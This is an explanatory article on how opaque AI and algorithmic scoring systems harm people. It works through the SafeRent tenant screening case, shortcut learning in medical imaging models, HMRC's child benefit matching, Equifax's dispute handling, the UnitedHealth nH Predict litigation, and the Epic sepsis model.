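# Explainability failures in AI systems and the harm they do to users

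## What is an explainability failure?

An explainability failure occurs when people who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output, or are subject to it, get no explanation of it or get one that is false, unintelligible or useless to them. Banks, landlords, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to score and classify people, and the staff who pass on the result often cannot say what produced it. Such a failure is separate from a mistake in the decision itself, since a decision can be correct but unexplained, or wrong but fully explained.

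In May 2021, a property management company in eastern Massachusetts emailed Mary Louis, a security guard, that a "third party service" had denied her tenancy. According to The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), screening software called SafeRent had given Louis a score of 324, and she needed 443. Its 11-page report did not show how the software calculated the score or what it meant. Louis had a low credit score and some card debt, but she also had a glowing reference from her landlord of 17 years and a government housing voucher that would pay part of her rent. She appealed and sent references. According to *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024), the company replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome."

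The company blamed the software, but SafeRent's report indicated that the company had set the cut-off. SafeRent later argued in court that it only scored applicants and left the final decision to landlords. Both positions have some merit, because scoring an applicant is different from deciding whether to accept them.

### From data to decision

In this setting, a model is a mathematical function that takes in facts about a person as numbers, called features, and returns a score. Developers use a training procedure to fit the function to records of past cases with known outcomes, rather than writing it by hand. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives a small lending example with 160 invented borrowers and two features, age and savings.

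| Past borrowers | Repaid | Did not repay | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, savings below 60,000 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Under 60, savings of 60,000 or more | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 60 or over, savings below 60,000 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 60 or over, savings of 60,000 or more | 10 | 30 | 25% |

Training here means counting how many people of each type repaid, and the share who did can serve as the score for the next applicant of that type. The lender then picks a threshold, which, unlike the scores, does not come from the data. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) writes *f(x)* for the score of a person with features *x* and *t* for the threshold, and the application succeeds when *f(x)* ≥ *t*. With *t* at 50%, only the under-60s with savings get a loan. If the lender lowers it to 30%, older applicants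 without savings get one too, while older applicants with savings still do not, because the model reproduces an oddity in the counts.

This model is interpretable, meaning that its form is simple enough for people to follow directly how it produces its output. Commercial models may take in hundreds of features and combine them in ways that no table could show. A random forest, a popular method for this kind of data, combines the results of many branching sets of rules. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of small calculations. Developers can also end up with several models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for a particular applicant, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. When people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output, the model is called opaque, or a black box.

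### Where opacity comes from

In the 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, traced opacity to deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge among the people affected, and the scale and complexity of the models.

New York City's school admissions lottery is an example of secrecy. A matching algorithm assigns children to schools by combining priority rules with random numbers, and officials do not disclose the process to families. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) report that officials justify this by citing trade secrets and the fear that parents would game the system. They think fears of gaming justify far less secrecy than institutions claim. Disclosure invites gaming only if the criterion is a rough proxy for what the institution wants to know, people can change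 the measured feature with little expense or effort, and the change raises their score without making them more deserving. People cannot change their age, for example, and a borrower who starts saving after learning that savings count has become a better risk. The trade-secret argument is weakest where a public agency designs its own system, since the public has already paid for the work.

Publishing everything would still leave many people unable to understand the system. Suppose a lender released its whole scoring formula, say a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights the features and adds them up. A statistician would understand it quickly, but most borrowers would understand no more than before. This lack of technical knowledge is the second of Burrell's sources of opacity.

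A statistician can't explain the output of a deep neural network either. When such a network reads an X-ray and reports that the patient's bones have finished growing, its developers can inspect every number inside it and still not know why those numbers yield that answer. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this "standard" opacity. The paper calls opacity "shallow" when, for example, a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided" but could find out the reasons, and "deep" when no expert could remove it.

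The source of the opacity matters because an order to disclose can end secrecy but does little about complexity. Institutions also have a motive to blame complexity when the real obstacle is their own unwillingness to disclose. Cofone and Strandburg argue that commentators often overstate technical opacity, since a firm can reveal what data it trained a model on and how often the model errs, however hard the model's inner workings are to understand. They are right about oversight by regulators and the public, but an error rate would not have told Louis why she scored 324.

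### Transparency, interpretability, explanation

Writers on AI often use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes them by the question each can answer: transparency "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what that means to the user. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines the terms differently. An explanation is the information a system provides about the cause of an output, transparency is the degree to which the system discloses its inner workings and training data, and interpretability is how far a particular person can take in that information and use it. By this definition, the same system can be interpretable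 to its developer but not to a patient. The term "interpretable model" refers only to the form of the model.

Louis got a little transparency. She learned the vendor's name, her score and the cut-off, and she got no explanation at all.

Developers have to explain an opaque model's output by applying a separate method afterward, which produces a post-hoc explanation. This may be a feature attribution, which estimates how much each input counted for or against the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can misrepresent how the model produced its output. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

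Even a faithful explanation may not answer the person's question. Müller points out that people who ask "why?" about a refusal want a justification as well as a cause. In the lending table, a 65-year-old applicant with ample savings is refused because of age. That fully explains the cause, but few people would accept it as a justification.

### Four kinds of failure

Louis's case is the simplest kind of explainability failure, in which the person receives no explanation. Many people know less than she did because, as The Guardian notes, institutions often do not tell them that an algorithm was involved.

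A false explanation can be harder to spot than a missing one. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a hypothetical 30-year-old, Ann, whose loan application a model rejects. When the vendor runs SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, on the raw data, age appears highly important. If the vendor first groups ages into ranges, age appears to matter less, although the model has not changed. A vendor worried about an age-discrimination claim could present only the second explanation. The rejection could still be correct, because Ann might be a poor credit risk. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes whether a decision is correct from whether the explanation correctly describes the process behind it, since a system can succeed at either and fail at the other.

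An explanation can also fail because the reader cannot understand it. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg (2026) shows people the sentence "The customer did not get a loan because their Credit Score was 56.95" and asks whether they understand the scale and know what the feature measures. The sentence could be entirely faithful to the model and still leave a customer unsure whether the score is out of 100 or who calculated it. Adding detail does not always help. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed account may describe the process accurately but be too hard for some readers to follow, and that a short, clear one may leave much out.

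An explanation can also be true and clear but useless. US lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and many companies list the features with the highest attribution scores. Cheon and colleagues trained a model on a lending dataset and looked at one person it turned down. The person could not change some of the four top-ranked features, such as age, and no change to the others, such as the share of available credit in use, would have brought approval. Two features that could have reversed the decision, monthly income and multiple credit lines, were not on the list. Cheon and colleagues call this "reasons without recourse." Recourse is what a person can change about themselves to get a better decision next time, and some people have none. For example, in the lending table with the threshold at 50%, a 65-year-old cannot get a loan by saving more.

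Advice can also become outdated. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, whose lender says that a balance of $14,000 would have secured the loan. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. The lender's statement was correct for her at 32, but a sufficiently complex model may reject her at 34 with the same balance or even a larger one, and she could not have known this from the lender's letter.

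Whether an explanation is useful depends on what the person wants to do. Louis had paid her rent on time for at least 16 years, so recourse was of little use to her. She needed contestability, the ability to show that a decision already made was wrong and have it reversed. To do that, she had to know whether the score took her voucher into account, and her lawsuit alleged that it did not. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, also treats clarity of format and the ability to exercise one's rights as separate themes.

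### Operators and decision subjects

The operator is the person who works with the AI's output, such as a doctor, loan officer or caseworker. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles, separating the operator, who enters the data and reads the result, from the "executor", who decides what to do about it. In a clinic the doctor usually fills both of these roles, and "operator" can refer to both.

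An operator needs a reason before the decision, to judge whether to follow the output in this case. The operator has to check whether the inputs are right and whether the system was built for this sort of case. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple. A person who accepts its answer without question will record the apple as a species of bird. Following an output when it is wrong is called over-reliance, or automation bias.

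A decision subject generally needs an explanation after the decision. Tomsett and colleagues note that the person may be curious, or may want to challenge or change the outcome. In their examples, a loan applicant wants to know how to earn a lower risk score, and a defendant in a bail hearing may want to show that the decision was discriminatory. These aims can conflict with the operator's, since a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it.

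An operator cannot explain a decision to the person it affects without knowing the reason for it. The property manager who showed Louis the apartment expected no problem with her application, and Louis's lawyer, Todd Kaplan, told The Guardian that even landlords "don't know the ins and outs" of the score.

### The harm from the decision and the harm from the silence

Chris Robinson, aged 75, applied to a senior living community in California and got a low score from a screening program. He later learned that the program had matched him with a 33-year-old Texan of the same name who had a conviction for littering. According to the lawsuit described in Jacobin's *Artificial Intelligence Is Driving Discrimination in the Housing Market* (2023), Robinson eventually corrected the error but still lost the apartment and his application fee. Delay can add to the harm of such an error, because a screening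 company has 30 days to answer a request for correction, The Markup reports, and a landlord may not hold an apartment that long. In Louis's case, no court ruled on whether her score was wrong, because SafeRent settled for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault. The lack of a reason hurt her either way, since she had to dispute the score without knowing what it was based on.

The harm can be physical. People with disabilities in Arkansas suddenly lost hours of state-funded home care because of an automated assessment, and a program there once concluded that a patient had no foot problems because the foot was missing. The harm can be financial, as for Louis, who ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more, or reputational, as when a stranger's conviction appeared on Robinson's application. It can also be psychological. Louis described a sense of defeat to Bedayn ("There is no beating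 the system"), and philosophers use the term "hermeneutic harm" for the lasting distress of being unable to make sense of what has happened to you.

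## How does an AI error reach a person without being caught?

An error like the one that made Chris Robinson lose his apartment has to get past several people before it does harm. Developers test a model before anyone uses it, an operator looks at its output, the person the decision is about can object, and someone may hear an appeal. Any of them could stop the error if they knew what the output was based on, but they often don't know.

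### The developer's tests

Developers usually hold back some of their records during training and then test the model on them. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts deaths, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUC means that the model ranks people well in the records used to evaluate it, regardless of which cues it relies on. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on a convenient cue that does not represent the intended medical relationship, so the model fails when the cue disappears or reverses.

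The classic example is a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system in the same project produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

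Asthma patients with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Doctors needed to know how these patients would fare without that care, which the records could not show. A model that learned from the records that asthma lowers the risk of death could recommend sending home patients who needed intensive care. Testing the model on held-back records could not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had received the same care.

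The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the rule too. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they kept the networks out of the planned trial because they could not tell what similar rules the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have survived because doctors treated them more aggressively. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them correct it by changing one number.

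Their caution looks justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained an interpretable model on the records of 9,847 of these patients and found the asthma rule again. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Whether such a rule is an error depends on how people use the model. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to forecast deaths under normal care, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

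Image models can pick up cues that nobody meant to include. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images and 1% of the NIH images counted as pneumonia, so ranking images by institution alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

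A second network could identify which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the source. This alone does not prove that the pneumonia model relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, since a model can contain a cue without using it. To check, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution.

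| Pneumonia rate in training images | AUC at the same two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did in the developer's own test and the larger the gap between that result and its result on patients from elsewhere. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the gap in the second row is too large to be explained by chance.

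Newer models have the same weakness. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained models to detect a collapsed lung from X-rays in which 75% of the patients with the condition had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together and 0.23 where they did not, which is much worse than guessing. Doctors have yet to treat a patient who has a collapsed lung and no drain, so the model would do worst on the people who most needed a diagnosis. Kina and Petersen selected the images to produce this effect, so their figures do not show how often it happens in hospitals. Models built on large pretrained image systems did better overall but still relied on the drain.

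Adjusting the scores separately for patients with and without a drain raised the 0.23 to 0.73, so the network had also learned some real signs of disease. But a developer can make this adjustment only after finding out that drains are the problem.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026) describes a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. The models were supposed to detect features such as BRAF gene mutations from microscope images. A model could instead rely on another trait that often accompanies the mutation, and accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested only patients who shared such a trait. For some tasks the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a prediction based only on tumour grade, which pathologists already assess.

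Zech and colleagues and the Warwick team found these problems by testing the models at another hospital or within narrower groups of patients, without explaining any individual output. A developer who suspects a particular cue can do the same. But a readable model also reveals rules that nobody suspected. At Mount Sinai, the researchers had to look through the images to learn that the emergency department and the wards used different brands of scanner, a difference that a network could detect every time.

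### The operator's review

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying child benefit to thousands of families it suspected of having moved abroad. Computers had matched benefit claims against Home Office travel records. The matching did not use a trained model, but its errors had to pass the same kinds of checks as an AI system's would. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces what happened at each check.

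The travel records came mainly from details that passengers give before they travel, so someone who booked a flight but stayed at home could appear to have left. HMRC knew this, and during a pilot in 2024 experienced staff checked each person's payroll records before contacting them. They dropped 12% of the matches because the person still seemed to be working in the UK. Those staff were not available when the full scheme began in August 2025, so HMRC brought in temporary workers. It decided the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, even though payments stopped as soon as a case opened.

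HMRC opened 23,794 cases. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the claimants were ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out of the investigation after a payroll check. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never took their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. GB News' *HMRC warning* quotes a childminder who lost her benefit even though she had no passport.

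An operator who sees only that a person "left the UK" has little reason to look for evidence that they stayed, which an operator who knows the match is based on a booking can do. But knowing the reason was not enough here, since HMRC understood the weakness of its data and still removed the step that dealt with it. An operator can also accept a wrong output even when the reason for it is clearly shown, which is a form of over-reliance.

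### One error, thousands of people

An error in a shared system affects everyone who fits the same pattern. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland crossed a land border on the way back, so the flight data contained no return journey and the system flagged them as possibly living abroad. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC noticed the change only after the scheme had started, because the proportion of claimants with a match looked the same as before.

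The credit bureau Equifax sold wrong credit scores to lenders after test code got into a live scoring server, according to *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, a case summary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In a January 2025 press release, the National Consumer Law Center dated the fault to March 2022 and put the number of people affected in the hundreds of thousands. A borrower usually sees one score and a lender sees only its own applicants, so neither was well placed to notice that the errors were widespread.

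### The objection and the appeal

The person affected by a decision is often the best person to spot wrong data, if someone tells them which data the decision used. A parent who learns that HMRC is relying on a particular flight may be able to settle the matter with a note from the airline or the hospital. Without that information, a parent asked to prove residence in general has to guess what caused the suspicion and send whatever might answer it.

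HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions to people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area. It handled over 22,500 calls about the scheme. At the end of October it stopped opening cases, and over the following weeks it brought back a simpler payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by phone. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the cases in which the claimant turned out to be eligible.

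Equifax receives about 765,000 disputes a month from people who think their credit files are wrong. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) describes how it handled them. Equifax usually sent the company that had reported the debt one or two numeric codes representing the complaint, sometimes with a short note and any documents the person had sent. The company replied with a two-digit code, and Equifax accepted the vast majority of these answers without review, even if the person's documents contradicted them. Its staff did not look at most documents people submitted online.

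After a person disputed the same item twice within 90 days, Equifax presumed that any more disputes about it were frivolous unless they contained new information. But it did not tell people when or why it had rejected their documents, so they could not know what new information to send. Some letters said both that Equifax had verified the disputed item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. Equifax agreed to pay $15 million without admitting or denying the findings.

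### Who holds the evidence?

A lending decision may pass through several companies. A bank reports a debt, a credit bureau adds it to a file, a software vendor supplies the formula that turns the file into a score, and a lender sets the threshold. The applicant deals with the lender, which may know only the score and its own threshold. If the score came from Equifax's faulty server, the lender could honestly tell a rejected applicant that the reason was a low score, and have no way to discover that the score was wrong.

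Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), argues that European law has become better at identifying who must answer for a decision than at ensuring they have the evidence to do so. Companies that build an AI service into their own software often record what goes in and what comes out, but not the model version, the settings or the thresholds. If the vendor has updated the model by the time someone complains, it may be impossible to tell which version produced the result.

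An Italian case shows how this separation looks to an applicant, although the regulator did not find that the decision was automated. A woman applied for a loan through Poste Italiane, the postal company, and Deutsche Bank refused it. According to Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026), the bank told Italy's data protection authority that applicants receive only the outcome, through Poste, and none of the credit analysis. The bank could send Poste a note with its reasons, which Poste could pass on to the applicant. In October 2026 the authority fined both companies because neither company's privacy notice named the other as a recipient of her data. An applicant who reads such a notice may send her questions to the company that did not make the decision.

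The position paper *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) argues that many harms from AI come from breakdowns in how people and systems work together, and that operators need logs and records of data sources as well as explanations. It tests no remedy, but the child benefit and Equifax cases support its account of the cause. In both, someone had information that could have exposed the error, but the process did not get it to the person making the decision.

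### Would an explanation have helped?

We can judge how much a missing explanation contributed to a harm by asking what would have happened if the AI had made the same error, but the person best placed to catch it had received a true explanation they could understand in time to act. The explanation might have prevented the harm, shortened it or made no difference.

In the pneumonia project, researchers were able to prevent harm because they saw a readable rule before any patient depended on the networks. For many of the child benefit families, an explanation after payments had stopped could only shorten the harm. Earlier notice could have prevented it. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments.

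Many people who disputed their Equifax files already knew what was wrong and had sent proof. A better explanation of the original entry would not have helped them, because they needed someone to read the proof. An explanation of why Equifax had rejected their documents might have shortened the dispute. Whether an explanation would have helped can therefore depend on which one was missing and whether the person receiving it could change the result.

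The same test works for correct decisions. HMRC was right to stop paying claimants who had moved abroad, and an explanation would not have entitled them to the money. But a family that does not know why its payments stopped cannot tell whether to appeal or to plan without them. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 people that it was still investigating their disputes when it had already finished. Even where Equifax had reached the right answer, someone waiting for the result before applying for a mortgage could have lost months, which an accurate notice would have prevented.

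## What happens to patients when medical AI gives no reasons?

Insurers and public agencies may use models to limit the care they pay for, and hospitals may use models that mislead staff about who is ill. Most public evidence about refused care comes from lawsuits, which mix court findings with claims not yet proven.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people. They cover post-acute care, such as a stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care with a tool called nH Predict. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which patients and their families filed against UnitedHealth, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database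 of six million patients to predict how long the patient will need to stay and when they should go home.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. The injury kept him inactive for a month, so his physical therapy began only around the start of July. UnitedHealth stopped paying for the nursing facility on July 20, writing that "more inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary." The therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced mobility. When the family appealed, the company replied that Lokken could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming. The family says it paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died at the facility a year later, which comes to roughly $150,000.

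The families allege that nH Predict overrode the patients' own doctors. They also say that naviHealth aimed to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and disciplined employees who departed from the projections. The table gives their account of what happened to four other patients.

| Patient | Refusal | Result of appeal | Alleged consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glennette Kell | Nursing coverage ended after two weeks, while she could not walk | Won, then lost against a later refusal | Paid about $10,000 |
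| Carol Clemens | Nursing coverage ended after about two weeks | Lost | Fell three days after going home and had a brain bleed three days later |
| Frank Perry | Nursing coverage ended after about ten days | Lost twice | Went home and fell the next day |
| Darlene Buckner | No approval for rehabilitation or nursing care after heart surgery | Won nursing care the next day | Delay and complications |

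UnitedHealth denies the allegations. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) quotes a company statement that the tool, nH Predict, is "used as a guide" to inform caregivers about the help a patient may need. In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. It says they send doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the tool to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, according to the filing.

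The two accounts differ on who decides, but the tool could affect a patient's coverage even if the company's version is correct. A short projection may lead someone to consider sooner whether to stop paying, even if a doctor then decides without looking at the projection.

Some of the refusals may not have involved the tool. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using it for advance approvals in May 2023, six months before Buckner's refusal. It also says naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, and the families have offered no evidence to the contrary.

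### The 90% error rate

The 90% error rate that critics often cite for nH Predict comes from the families' lawsuit and refers to the share of challenged refusals that were reversed, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all refusals that were wrong. Outside reviewers also upheld the refusals in Clemens's and Perry's cases.

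The families' claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal relies on a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a separate kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. By these figures, appeals overturned about one refusal in ten, and patients did not appeal most of the others.

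### What the courts have decided

No court has found that nH Predict wrongly denied anyone care. In his February 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let two of the families' seven claims proceed: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to deal fairly under a contract. Federal Medicare law blocked the other five.

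Patients must normally complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue, and none of these patients had. Tunheim waived the requirement because the families alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process. Judges must treat allegations as true at this stage, so the waiver does not establish that the company did either.

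The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The families could win by proving that a tool took the doctors' place, without proving its predictions were inaccurate.

The families also cite a promise to explain refusals in writing. UnitedHealth replies that federal regulators control the content of its notices, and that patients receive a detailed explanation only if they appeal. Patients therefore have to decide whether to appeal before they see the detailed reasons. The families also allege that employees refused requests for nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary. Kell says the company would not tell her which doctor had decided against her.

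On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted much of the families' request for documents from UnitedHealth. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also produce records of its internal AI review board and of how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. It can withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines, which Elkins considered irrelevant to a contract claim. The families may therefore learn how staff used the projections but still be unable to work out why a patient got a particular number of days. The law firm ArentFox Schiff adds in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the public will not see the documents.

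Elkins left open whether the tool decides coverage. She cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That supports the families' suspicion, but UnitedHealth adopted the new reviewing company and the new tool together, so we can't tell from the increase alone how much each contributed.

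In August 2026 the two sides were arguing about how to measure the loss. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families' lawyers say one measure is the extra premium patients paid for a professional review they did not get. This would compensate patients whether or not their health suffered. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, still denies the central allegations. The families have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

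Other insurers face similar claims. Humana, which also used naviHealth, is being sued, and Mealey's (2025) reported that a federal judge in Kentucky had let part of the lawsuit proceed.

### Would reasons have helped these patients?

A fuller letter might not have changed much for Lokken. His family appealed immediately, and the therapist's notes already contradicted the company's view. Seeing the projection could have been more useful, if the projection influenced the decision. Lokken had been injured for more than two months but in therapy for less than three weeks, and a comparison based on diagnosis, age and physical function might have missed the delay before therapy. A doctor or relative who saw the comparison could have pointed out the delay.

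Kell won an appeal without seeing any projection. But UnitedHealth sent her another refusal the day before the reviewer announced the decision, so she needed secure coverage more than a better explanation. Reasons may matter most to patients who never appeal, because they have to judge their chances from a short notice.

### Home-care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

In Arkansas and Idaho, lawyers were able to examine the formulas that had reduced people's care. Both were much simpler than a neural network, and they were opaque mainly because the states had not explained them.

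Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person should get from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The state replaced this with a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and gave each group a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. Litigation revealed that a software company had installed a version of the formula that failed to account for diabetes. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

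In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula. The evidence of harm included people going without food, staying in soiled clothes or missing treatments after losing hours of care. In May 2018 a county judge barred the state from using the formula because officials had not properly notified the public before adopting it, not because of the coding errors.

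Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When people's budgets fell, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the residents, later found that the state had built the formula from past records after discarding about two-thirds of them because they contained mistakes or made no sense. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. The following year, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the residents' right to due process, and ordered the state to correct it.

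In Arkansas, a worksheet showing how each condition affected the result might have let a person with diabetes, or the nurse who assessed them, notice that the formula had ignored the diabetes. Instead, people lived with reduced hours of care while lawyers worked out what had gone wrong. In Idaho, a faithful explanation of how one person's budget was calculated would not have revealed the discarded records. Residents also needed to know how the state had built the formula and whether anyone had tested it.

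### The Epic sepsis model

When a hospital relies on a faulty warning system, the patient may have no refusal to appeal. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sells hospitals a proprietary model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff.

Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation of it in 2021. They studied 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed,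 research finds*.

Wong and colleagues also tested the model as an alarm. At the threshold they examined, it would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%). Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so some alerts could have been useful.

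The two sets of results differed partly because each side defined success differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, a method that one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team also excluded scores produced after a clinician had already intervened. A warning that comes after treatment has started may look accurate in the records, but it is too late to help the patient.

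These figures describe an early version of the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports later research, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses. Epic has since introduced a version that hospitals can adapt to their own patients. The company told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that researchers had independently validated this version at four health systems and published the results in 2026, but its statement gave no accuracy figures. Researchers are checking other suppliers' products in the same way. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared a supplier's figures with the model's performance at two children's emergency departments.

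A reason attached to each alert might have helped a nurse dismiss some false alarms, but it would not have helped the patients the model missed, because there was no alert to explain. A hospital could have protected them better by testing the model on its own patients before relying on it, and by making sure staff did not treat the lack of an alert as reassurance.

### Evidence of injury

There is little direct evidence that opacity itself injures patients. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare the health of similar patients whose doctors or insurers did and did not receive reasons. The Epic evaluations measured how well a model predicts sepsis, and Wong and colleagues did not establish that any patient was hurt because staff relied on it. In Arkansas the physical harm is well documented, but it came from the loss of care. The lack of an explanation probably prolonged that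 loss, but nobody has measured by how much.

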